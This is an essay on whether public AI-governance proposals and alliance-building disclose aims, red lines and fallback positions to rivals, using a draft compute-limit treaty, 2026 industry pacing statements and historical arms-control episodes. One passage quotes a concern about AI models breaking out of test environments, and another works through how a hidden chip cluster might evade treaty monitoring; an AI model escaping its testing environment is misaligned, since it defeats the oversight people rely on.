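# Must Building AI Norms and Coordinating Allies Reveal Strategy That Rivals Can Exploit?

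## What is disclosed, to whom, and why it matters

International rules for artificial intelligence (AI) depend on persuasion. A government, company or research group that wants others to accept a limit on AI has to explain what it fears, what it intends and what it would settle for, and rivals can usually read the explanation too. These actors hope to build norms, which are shared expectations about how states or companies should behave, whether or not they are law. In the process they risk revealing their strategy, which here means their aims, red lines, plans, capabilities and fallback positions.

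A government that wants its allies to adopt a limit on dangerous AI training already has a detailed model for its proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty, article by article, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems until it is safe to continue.

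A government that took up the draft would have to name the capability it fears. Scher and colleagues fear superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and AI that can automate AI research, which might come shortly before it. They measure training by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller runs.

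Allies would then ask how the coalition would detect cheating. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, so under the proposal the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

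That candour helps an ally decide whether to sign the treaty, but it also helps a cheat work out how to evade it. By the paper's estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations. At the same speed per chip, a hidden cluster of 100 would take about four months, which anyone can calculate from the published text.

A rival can read the concessions just as easily. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would cede the American lead in AI and that inspections might leak sensitive information. Any monitoring scheme faces this trade-off between transparency and security. To make inspection tolerable, they would give foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that matter for national security. If these terms came from a government, a rival who read them would know part of what it was ready to concede before talks began, and which kind of building to label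 as military to limit inspection.

Scher and colleagues work outside government, though, and their estimates rest on public reasoning. A rival would learn more from the same statements if they came from a state with spy satellites, because it would assume that the state had checked them. Keeping quiet does not always hide a weakness. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect, and anyone could infer that weakness from the treaty's terms.

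### Six kinds of disclosure and five audiences

"Disclosing strategy" can mean revealing at least six things, each with different risks. An actor can disclose its aims and reasons, its red lines (the acts or capabilities that would trigger a response), or its own capabilities. It can also disclose its methods of detection, its fallback positions (the terms it would accept if its opening offer failed), or evidence of its compliance, such as records of what its chips have been running.

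| Item | Who needs it, and why | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and reasons | The home public, to accept the costs; undecided states, to judge whether the rule is fair | Learn which developments worry the speaker most, and pursue or fake them |
| Red lines | Rivals, to avoid crossing them by accident; allies, to know when to act; companies, to know which projects to avoid | Work just below the line, or test whether the response comes |
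| Capabilities | Allies, to judge whether the speaker can deliver | Measure the gap and aim at the weak points |
| Methods of detection | Allies and undecided states, to trust that cheating will come to light | Move the work to where detection is poor |
| Fallback positions | The actor's own negotiators, and perhaps its closest allies | Refuse the opening offer and wait |
| Evidence of compliance | Everyone who has accepted the limit, rivals included | Extract military or commercial secrets from the records |

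Rivals appear twice in the middle column because some disclosures are meant for them. A red line deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, and a rival that has limited its own training will want proof that others have done the same. In the draft treaty, China is both the competitor whose secret projects the United States would most fear and a founding member of the council that would run the agreement. By contrast, hardly anyone outside the negotiating team needs to know its fallback positions, and a rival can use them immediately.

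Information about capabilities is harder to classify. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused AI development without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Both an ally deciding whether to back a pause and a Chinese planner deciding whether to speed up development need an estimate like this.

Speakers can rarely address these audiences one at a time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the United States pursue coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", and adds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A senator in Washington may find the combination reassuring, while an official in Beijing reads an offer to cooperate alongside a plan to keep China behind. Governments send mixed messages too. Amodei credits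 the White House with steps in September 2026 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but by 2 October The Star had published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), leaving allied governments to guess American policy from conflicting signals.

### Norms, cheap talk, costly signals and the disclosure dilemma

A norm can work without a treaty. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. The conference led to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Scher and colleagues cite the conference as evidence that scientists will sometimes accept limits on their own research when they are unsure they can contain the danger.

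Much of the effort to build such norms consists of cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and that the sender loses nothing by sending. Listeners believe such messages only if the sender has some reason to be truthful. The accord that President Trump and the leaders of six large American technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is close to cheap talk. The companies committed themselves to internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight of their most advanced systems, but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, reported that the text creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A signatory that skipped its audits would risk some embarrassment, but a company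 with no intention of complying could still have signed as easily as one that planned to comply fully.

A costly signal is evidence of sincerity because sending it would harm an insincere sender too much to be worthwhile. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. A company that planned to break those commitments would be letting in people who could expose it. Anthropic announced the plan in September, but the signal became costly only when evaluators started work, which they had done by November. The access that makes the signal believable also makes it risky to send, partly because evaluators see training processes that the company keeps from competitors.

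Anyone who holds information faces a disclosure dilemma when sharing it would help cooperation but would also help a rival or expose how they obtained it. Carnegie and Carson (2019) developed the idea from nuclear intelligence in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They argue that states often want to reveal that another state is breaking the rules, but hold back for fear of exposing sources and methods, meaning the people, sensors and techniques behind the finding. Suppose an intelligence service learns of an undeclared enrichment plant from an engineer who works there. Publishing the plant's floor plan would convince other states that it exists, but would also lead the plant's owners to look for the engineer.

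Passing the plan quietly to an inspectorate is less dangerous but still carries risk. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, judges that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and verification bodies, but concludes that arms control cannot be verified effectively without it.

Even a state with no source to protect might hesitate to publicize a violation. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicity about violations often weakens the rules it is meant to defend. It shows other states that cheating is more common than they knew, and it makes the violator seem more threatening. If they are right, an undecided government that hears of a secret data centre may conclude that the norm is failing and start building a data centre of its own.

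### Where the question came from

The dispute over open diplomacy is much older than AI. On 8 January 1918, in the first of *Wilson's Fourteen Points*, President Woodrow Wilson called on Congress to support "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", with diplomacy always in public view. He narrowed this demand five months later, just after the Senate rejected a proposal to discuss treaties in public. According to a cable in the Dominion's *Secret Diplomacy* (1918), he wrote to the senators that negotiations should go on without undue publicity and that finished treaties should be public. Wilson then negotiated in secret at the Paris Peace Conference, as the diplomat Harold Nicolson pointed out in a 1939 book that Mises Wire, an opinion site hostile to Wilson, quotes with approval. One can call this hypocrisy, but the June letter also offers a workable rule, under which governments publish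 their commitments and keep their fallback positions secret.

In AI, the argument began with research. OpenAI launched in 2015 with openness in its name, and Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI work should be open and which closed, noting that AI safety researchers disagreed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gave the question a lasting structure by separating openness about science and source code, about safety techniques, about capabilities and expected progress, and about goals and governance.

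Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as little else leaked along with them. He generally favored openness about goals too, because competitors who expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. Openness about code and science worried him more. If everyone has the same algorithms, the race becomes closer and the leader loses the option of slowing down. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build once the rest of the system works, a developer with a lead of less than six months must skip it or risk being overtaken by someone less careful. He saw openness about capabilities as mixed, since it helps society prepare but may also speed up the race.

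Bostrom also noted that a project could start open and close later, but that such reversible openness does not commit anyone to sharing the eventual benefits. The paper is an analysis without data, and Bostrom called it preliminary. Its advice also depends on a condition stated only in passing, that a project can open one dimension without revealing much about the others. That condition may not hold if rivals can piece together individually harmless fragments.

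On web forums for AI safety researchers, the argument then moved from code to strategy. Some participants had heard that a fair amount of strategy discussion was happening in private documents, and asked whether it should be made public. One objector thought public strategy work probably did more harm than good, because good work would run into information hazards (true information whose spread causes damage) and bad work would confuse people. Others replied that outside criticism improves ideas and that newcomers need something to learn from. A middle position was to work in private and publish the results, which resembles Wilson's letter to the Senate.

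Another participant cited the Space Shuttle. Its official justification, cheaper launches, was unconvincing, so Soviet planners inferred a hidden purpose and built a copy. If that account is right, an unconvincing public justification can influence a rival's actions as much as a true one.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offered a sharper test. The effect of a disclosure depends on what is shared, with whom and when, and on whether the would-be attacker would have learned it anyway. Attackers of middling ability gain most, because they can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against borrowing rules from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. That works because a patch is often quick to write and easy to distribute, whereas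 many harms from AI have no patch. Their subject was the misuse of research, so the test should be applied with care when the secret is a bargaining position. Still, it suggests that a great power with its own laboratories and spies may learn less from a public statement than a middling power would.

### Four views and three disputed questions

Some argue that norms need open debate, because people seldom follow rules if they have never heard the reasons for them. Others defend secrecy, arguing that strategy loses its value once a rival knows it. A third group would deliberately tell rivals a good deal, because they think a rival who misreads a red line is more dangerous than one who understands it. A fourth would tell each audience only what it needs to know.

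The disagreement is largely about facts. If inspectors can check compliance without exposing other secrets, the case for secrecy is much weaker. If allies and publics will act on claims they cannot check, governments can keep their evidence secret and still build a coalition. The last dispute is whether rivals gain anything new from public warnings and statements.

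## The view that norms need open debate

Supporters of open debate argue that a norm is a shared expectation, and people cannot share an expectation they have never heard of. They add that people who know only a rule's wording will often apply it badly. Suppose an engineer knows that a treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, but not why. The engineer could stay under the limit and still build a system that automates AI research, using a method the drafters did not foresee. A colleague who knew that the drafters feared automated AI research might notice the problem.

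A government that keeps its reasons secret will also find it hard to persuade undecided states, because it has to ask for their trust and many of them do not trust it yet. Nobody abroad can copy or defend the unpublished American framework for testing AI models, for example, without knowing its contents. Legislators at home are in much the same position. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* describes officials who claim inside knowledge, refuse to share it and assure everyone else that they would agree if they knew. It warns that using secrecy to limit debate can damage a government's credibility and legitimacy.

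People also have to understand the reasons for a rule after the officials who wrote it have left. A new government can see the drawbacks of a restriction it inherits. If the argument for the restriction is classified, few people outside government can defend it, and repealing it is easier than keeping it.

The boldest claim in the case for open debate is that a rival that learns why another state wants a limit may find that the reasoning fits its own situation. An official in Beijing has as much cause as one in Washington to fear an AI system that nobody can control, whatever they think of each other. A government can explain its reasons without publishing its fallback positions, which Wilson had already treated as a separate matter in his letter to the Senate.

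### Openness as a source of strength

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons while the first ones were being built. In July 1944 he warned the American and British governments that a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb. He made the argument public in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950).

Bohr argued that openness had to come before any agreement to control atomic weapons. Governments could not agree because they distrusted each other, and secrecy had added to that distrust by distorting what each knew of the other's conduct and motives. He wanted the countries that had pioneered the technology to offer openness, since they had the most valuable information to trade. They would have to publish their physics and also open every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, to international control.

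Bohr himself began in private, putting the idea to American statesmen on visits to the United States in 1946 and 1948 "without raising the delicate matter publicly". He turned to an open letter only when those approaches had failed. The letter was even less likely to reach the Soviet Union, the country it most needed to persuade. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr knew an open world would not come naturally to the Soviet Union and had therefore hoped to consult Moscow very early, while it was still an ally. *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985) introduced the first Russian version of the letter 35 years after Bohr wrote it.

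Soviet policy did open up soon afterwards. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's leading technical adviser on nuclear arms control, with helping to open Soviet nuclear-weapon and missile-defence programmes to international scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. That fits Bohr's hope that openness could ease an arms race. But the initiative came from Soviet reformers, not from the Western offer Bohr had proposed, so his plan remains largely untested.

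Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth, turned Bohr's appeal into an argument about national strength. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) granted that openness informs adversaries as well as citizens. The "weapon" is a country's own gain from openness minus its adversary's gain, and he thought this difference was positive in a long peacetime rivalry.

Kantrowitz's main reason was the way organisations deal with mistakes. They can correct ordinary errors without embarrassing anyone important, but cherished errors are ones that powerful people want to keep for prestige, politics or money. In open science, outsiders attack such errors at meetings and in journals, whereas in a secret project the dispute becomes a test of political strength. He also thought that secrecy spreads corruption, because staff see colleagues use secrecy for personal advancement and get away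 with it.

Kantrowitz was writing about military technology, but officials can also cling to errors in norms. If a ministry has chosen the wrong threshold for dangerous AI training and the minister's reputation depends on it, outside researchers are the most likely to object, provided they can see the threshold.

Kantrowitz accepted some secrecy. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down incoming missiles. An attacker might defeat it by sending decoys with the warheads. Kantrowitz would have kept the design of any particular decoy secret, because an enemy who knew it could pick the decoy out more easily. But he wanted open academic research, separate from the classified work, on the general science of telling decoys from warheads. Without it, the public had no way to judge whether the whole system could work. He also accepted secrecy about submarine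 positions, and thought that an organisation newly created for an emergency could use secrecy well for a short time.

Critics have pointed out that the essay offers few examples and fewer sources. Private companies routinely develop products in secret and continue to function. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, probably discovered an important method of attacking ciphers years before academics published it. Kantrowitz partly answers the point about companies, since he objected to work that escapes both public scrutiny and the market, and customers can eventually reject a bad product. The wartime atomic bomb project, which also succeeded in secret, fits his exception for emergencies.

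The NSA is harder to explain away, because it had been secretive for decades. Kantrowitz drew the opposite lesson from the agency. A former director, Admiral Bobby Inman, had objected to open research on codes because it might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that if a few academics could find what foreign secret services had missed, they could probably find what the NSA had missed too.

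The case for open debate depends heavily on whether the harm from secrecy grows over time. If it does, a secretive institution will eventually perform worse than an open one would have. If the harm stays roughly constant, a government may reasonably accept it for decades. Nobody in this debate has measured it, but the long survival of secret agencies is at least some evidence that secrecy does not steadily weaken an institution.

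Experience in computer security supports a narrower version of Kantrowitz's argument. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. Relying on this secrecy is risky because it creates a false sense of security and turns away outsiders who would have found the flaws. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy stole the system. Someone drafting an AI treaty could apply a similar test. If a limit on training works only while rivals do not know how inspectors look for violations, a single leak could make it ineffective.

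### Ideas that reached the other side

The best-known case of a rival taking up published reasoning is nuclear arms control. Around 1960, American strategists developed a new theory of arms control, largely in public. The journal *Daedalus* devoted its autumn 1960 issue to the subject, and Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961. They argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, and can cooperate to avoid it while remaining rivals.

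These strategists thought the number of weapons mattered less than whether either side could gain by striking first. By this reasoning, missile defences could leave both sides worse off. A country that could shoot down most of a retaliatory strike might feel safe enough to attack, and its rival would build more missiles to make sure that some got through.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced the theory's spread in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). On his account, a network of American scientists and strategists developed it and brought it into the Kennedy administration. Their Soviet counterparts then absorbed it through publications, official talks and unofficial meetings such as the Pugwash conferences of scientists from both blocs.

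At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued against missile defences. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily rejected the idea that a country was wrong to defend itself. Five years later, in 1972, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

This history is good evidence that explaining one's reasoning need not give a rival an advantage. Schelling and Halperin described a way of thinking about war without disclosing targets or war plans, and the United States was arguably safer if Soviet planners thought the same way. The history is weaker evidence that published arguments persuaded Soviet leaders. Many of the important conversations took place in private, and the Soviet Union had other reasons to sign the treaty, including the cost of missile defence and fear of American technology. Six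 American presidents kept the treaty before George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002, which gives some support to the claim that public reasons can survive a change of government.

A government may also try to spread a safety practice by describing its own. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described new locks on American nuclear weapons at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. The locks, called permissive action links, prevented anyone without the right code from arming a weapon. McNaughton let Moscow know that a rogue officer would have trouble starting a war, without explaining how to defeat the locks.

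Some later accounts say that McNaughton wanted the Soviet Union to fit similar locks. That was probably one of his aims, since he was close to Schelling and the speech dealt with restraint in military decisions. But he was also addressing Americans and their allies, who wanted to hear, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, that nobody could fire these weapons without permission. The Soviet Union did later fit locks, but the timing alone doesn't show that the speech was the reason.

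Outsiders sometimes reveal what a government would have preferred to keep quiet. In May 1995 the Human Rights Watch report *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* exposed several American programmes to develop battlefield lasers that could blind soldiers. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had pressed for a ban for years, but the United States had resisted. The report gave campaigners named weapons to object to shortly before a conference to review the treaty on inhumane conventional weapons. In September the Pentagon renounced lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and in October the conference adopted a protocol that banned them.

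The timing suggests that exposure helped, although the earlier campaign makes it hard to say how much. The American military also gave up relatively little, because the protocol still allows lasers that disable optical equipment, even if they blind someone by accident. Publicity might achieve less against a weapon that generals considered essential.

### The public calls of 2026

By 2026 many of the people calling for limits on AI were also building it. In late July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

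Anyone who read the statement, including rival governments, could learn that the industry thought it might be close to automating AI research. The statement also said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing down together. An early count of signatures found 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, which gave readers a rough picture of where support was strongest.

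The letter did not say how fast is too fast, who would decide, or how anyone would check. It also did not name China or mention human extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the second omission and complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's models breaking out of test environments or tomorrow's replacing humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought it the right choice, because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures. Such ambiguity is a difficulty for the openness view, because a norm needs reasons that people understand, but the broadest coalitions often form around reasons that each member can read differently.

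Amodei's November essay was much more specific. It proposed American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, while the proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. It also reports that the company is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

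Competitors can learn from those figures roughly when Anthropic plans to begin its next big training run. They can also compare the 14 days with the 60 to 90 to guess how much delay the company thinks it can accept alone, and how much it would accept only if the law bound everyone. The press noticed the disclosure at once. The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, puts the delay before the proposals.

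Amodei explains that Anthropic shares so much because other companies can adopt published safety techniques, and because detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be safe, Amodei writes, but does not say in that passage what evidence would change that belief.

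Some readers of Amodei's first essay on pacing distrusted its source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself. Because the proposal was published, critics can compare it with the company's interests, which they could not have done if Anthropic had lobbied in private, though publication does not remove the suspicion.

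The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November, is vaguer. The version on the Dutch government's website, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories reveal that they fear cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. Developers promise ways to shut models down, even during training, and the signatories want faster warnings of serious incidents.

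The Paris Call has no deadlines and sets no level of capability at which anyone must stop, and neither the United States nor China is among its signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained it lacked teeth. The signatories also agreed to publish only the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, without saying who decides what is sensitive, so a document that promises transparency could still let them withhold the most important results.

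At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. In September he had warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the November appeal, as reported, he did not say which AI systems the framework should cover or what should happen to a state that refused to join.

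Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also shows what some undecided states want in return for their support. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Public debate lets a government that hopes to recruit these states learn what they want. Xinhua is China's state news agency, so the public appeal it reported had at least reached part of the Chinese state. The coverage is little evidence of whether anyone in power there agreed, especially as the reports appeared on Xinhua's English-language site.

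### Does an offer to slow down help a rival?

Some critics think these calls for a slowdown do damage. Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Amodei's September plan would hurt the United States in both the race to superintelligence and the competition to supply the free, downloadable models that others build on. The announcement alone may do harm before anyone slows down, because Chinese leaders who hear that American companies want to slow down can wait for better terms, or speed up and close the gap.

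Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though they would all be better off if everyone slowed down. Taken literally and played only once, this game undercuts the objection, because a rival that is going to race anyway gains no new reason to race when it hears that its opponent would like to stop.

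The objection makes more sense if the contest resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants to keep going only if the other swerves. Announcing that one is ready to swerve is then a mistake, because it encourages the other driver to keep going. But perhaps each side would prefer to slow down if the other did too. If so, silence would keep both racing for fear of each other. Public statements alone cannot show which game the United States and China are playing, because either side can make them without meaning them.

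A conditional offer reduces the risk. The July letter asked for tools that could slow everyone, so a rival that declined to take part or sped up would have no existing slowdown to exploit. The rival would still learn that many American researchers were worried, and its negotiators might ask for more as a result.

Anthropic's own delay is unconditional, so the objection applies to it more strongly. How much it matters depends on the size of the lead. If the lead is around six months, as Scher and colleagues guessed, a six-week halt by every American company would use up about a quarter of it, and Anthropic is only one of those companies. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a third to a half, and the loss would recur if the wait applied to each new generation of models. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because companies could continue other research while they waited.

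According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replies to the worry about China that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Elsewhere, Anthropic has said publicly that it hopes democracies will have a commanding lead by 2028, with tighter controls on China's access to advanced computing power. This adds to the mixed message that Beijing hears in Amodei's proposals. Defenders of openness can answer that Chinese analysts would suspect a plan to preserve the American lead even if none were published, and that a published plan at least gives them specific terms to dispute.

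## The view that strategy should stay secret

A government can publish secret plans later, but it cannot take back what it has published. Defenders of secrecy see this as a reason to wait. A government that wrongly stays silent loses time and perhaps some goodwill, both of which it can try to recover, while a mistaken disclosure permanently gives the information to current and future rivals.

The disadvantages of disclosure also fall mostly on whoever discloses. Anthropic's training delay may reassure people everywhere, but Anthropic alone bears the disadvantage of having given its competitors a timetable. This explains why governments and companies prefer to let others speak first, but it is a weaker argument that they should stay silent, because if everyone waits, nobody gives the warning.

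Defenders of secrecy also expect rivals to use whatever they learn. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues that Americans wrongly assume China and Russia share their wish for stability, when both want to replace the existing world order. He doubts that more openness about weapons would change either country's mind. He would keep talking to both but not let the talks become negotiations.

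Trachtenberg also rejects the hopeful reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He argues that Soviet leaders signed it to hold back American technology, then carried out their greatest build-up of missiles designed to destroy enemy forces. The build-up did happen, but the treaty limited only defences, so Soviet leaders could have accepted the American argument about defences and still competed hard in everything else.

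### The number Japan was hiding

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington Naval Conference on 12 November 1921 with an offer to scrap many of them. He proposed to fix the three navies' strength in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, at 10:10:6, but Japan wanted 10:10:7.

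Hughes openly argued that the ratio froze the fleets as they stood, counting partly built ships, and that by this measure Japan's share was nearer 5 than 6. He repeated the argument in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a State Department cable urging his ambassador to press the Japanese government. Japan's aim was also public, since newspapers had quoted its chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, as wanting slightly more than 60 percent of the other navies' tonnage.

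With an American limit of about 500,000 tons, the gap between 60 and 70 percent came to about 50,000 tons, or one or two large battleships. Naval officers in both countries thought this difference might decide whether Japan could hold off the American fleet, according to the historian John Ferris (2015, *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*).

Neither side lost much by stating these aims. But Japan needed to hide how far it would retreat, and an American office in New York was reading its telegrams. The cryptographer Herbert Yardley ran the office, which he later called the Black Chamber, for the State and War Departments. *A Missionary Cryptographer*, a chapter of his memoirs (Yardley, 1931), describes 16 Japanese codes that his staff broke one after another. Within 40 days of receiving messages in the last code, they were reading new telegrams almost as quickly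 as the Japanese were.

On 28 November the Japanese government sent its delegates a list of concessions they could make, in order. If they could not get 10:7, they were to seek 10:6.5. If that failed too, they could accept 10:6, but should try to obtain a promise that nobody would strengthen bases in the Pacific.

Once Hughes had read this, he had no reason to offer more than 10:6. He "simply outstared the Japanese team", according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *A Brief History of Naval Cryptanalysis*, and Japan accepted the ratio in December. The treaty of February 1922 set the ratio at 5:5:3, with 1.75 each for France and Italy.

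The case shows why fallback positions need more protection than aims. Knowing that Japan wanted 70 percent, Hughes could tell only where its delegates would start. Once he learned from the telegram that they would take 60, he knew which demands he could safely refuse. Both governments could have lived with a range of deals, and he could now hold out for the end of that range that suited him.

Codebreaking may not have made the difference, though. Ferris thinks 5:5:3 might have emerged anyway, because Britain and the United States both demanded it and had strong bargaining positions. *The New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit, and ordinary diplomacy also revealed it, if a little later. In December, *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* reported that Foreign Minister Uchida was ready to yield on the ratio as part of a wider Pacific settlement, and that the emperor's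 advisers understood that Japan would not insist on 70 percent.

In return, Japan also got the limits it had asked for on the defences of British and American bases in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either country to attack Japan early in a war. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Hughes accepted this because he believed that Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. If he was right, he gave up bases he could not have had anyway. Japan was also the weakest of the three powers and would have fallen much further behind in an unlimited naval race. The theft of its fallback position probably left it with one or two fewer ships and did little harm to its security.

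Hughes kept his own negotiating position secret by settling it before the conference and telling few people. Because the talks took place in Washington, he had little need to telegraph instructions abroad. British codebreakers, who could read American codes, therefore found almost nothing useful, and his opening offer surprised the British delegation.

The British had the advantage at the London Naval Conference of 1930. Their codebreakers apparently read every foreign delegation's messages, while the United States had closed Yardley's office a few months earlier. The US Navy's own codebreakers had warned that the State Department's codes would become "hopelessly compromised" and had offered a safer system, but the offer was not taken up.

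Stealing a rival's negotiating position is useful only if there is a deal both sides would accept. At a naval conference in Geneva in 1927, the British were reading American and Japanese telegrams, but the talks still collapsed because Britain wanted more cruisers than the American government would match.

Yardley's later career shows how hard it is to undo a disclosure. He recalled officials' great fear that foreign governments would learn of his success, change their codes and wipe out years of work. In 1931, short of money after his office had closed, he published the whole story. The NSA's *Herbert O. Yardley Collection* describes a serious effect on the security of many nations' communications, including America's.

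### Foreign inspectors in germ laboratories

Secrecy is harder to justify for evidence of compliance than for a fallback position, because other countries need the evidence before they can trust a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. In 1995 diplomats in Geneva began negotiating a protocol to fill that gap. Their 2001 draft would have required states to declare their main biodefence sites and certain other laboratories and factories, and to accept visits to some of these sites and investigations of suspected violations.

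On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He argued that it would not help to catch cheats and would endanger national security and confidential business information. The first objection rests on the fact that a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a cheat can clean it before a visit.

On this view, the protocol would have risked exposing the secrets of states that complied without stopping those that didn't. An attacker could learn which germs a country's biodefence laboratories neglect from a list of the ones they study. An inspector who saw a drug factory's equipment or took a sample of its microbes might work out how the company makes a product that took it years to develop.

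Six weeks later *The New York Times* revealed some of America's secret biodefence work. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts bought on the open market, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and was planning to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials said all of this was defensive and therefore legal.

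Supporters of secrecy can point out that these projects involved real vulnerabilities that an enemy would have liked to know about. But the United States would surely have been alarmed to find a bomblet and a hidden germ factory in a hostile country, even if that country's officials had called them defensive. Secrecy protected the information, but it also spared the government from explaining the projects. The negotiations collapsed against the wishes of many American allies, leaving the convention without inspections.

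A similar worry might explain why the American framework for testing AI models remains unpublished, since a developer who knew the tests could train a model to pass them.

### Why weaker states hide their numbers

Weaker nuclear powers have their own argument for secrecy, based on the fear of a surprise attack. If a country has 20 nuclear missiles and its enemy knows exactly where they are, the enemy might believe it could destroy all 20 before any took off. But if the enemy suspects that another five are hidden on trucks in the mountains, it has to consider losing several cities. The weaker country gains this protection even if the five missiles do not exist, and would lose it by publishing an honest count.

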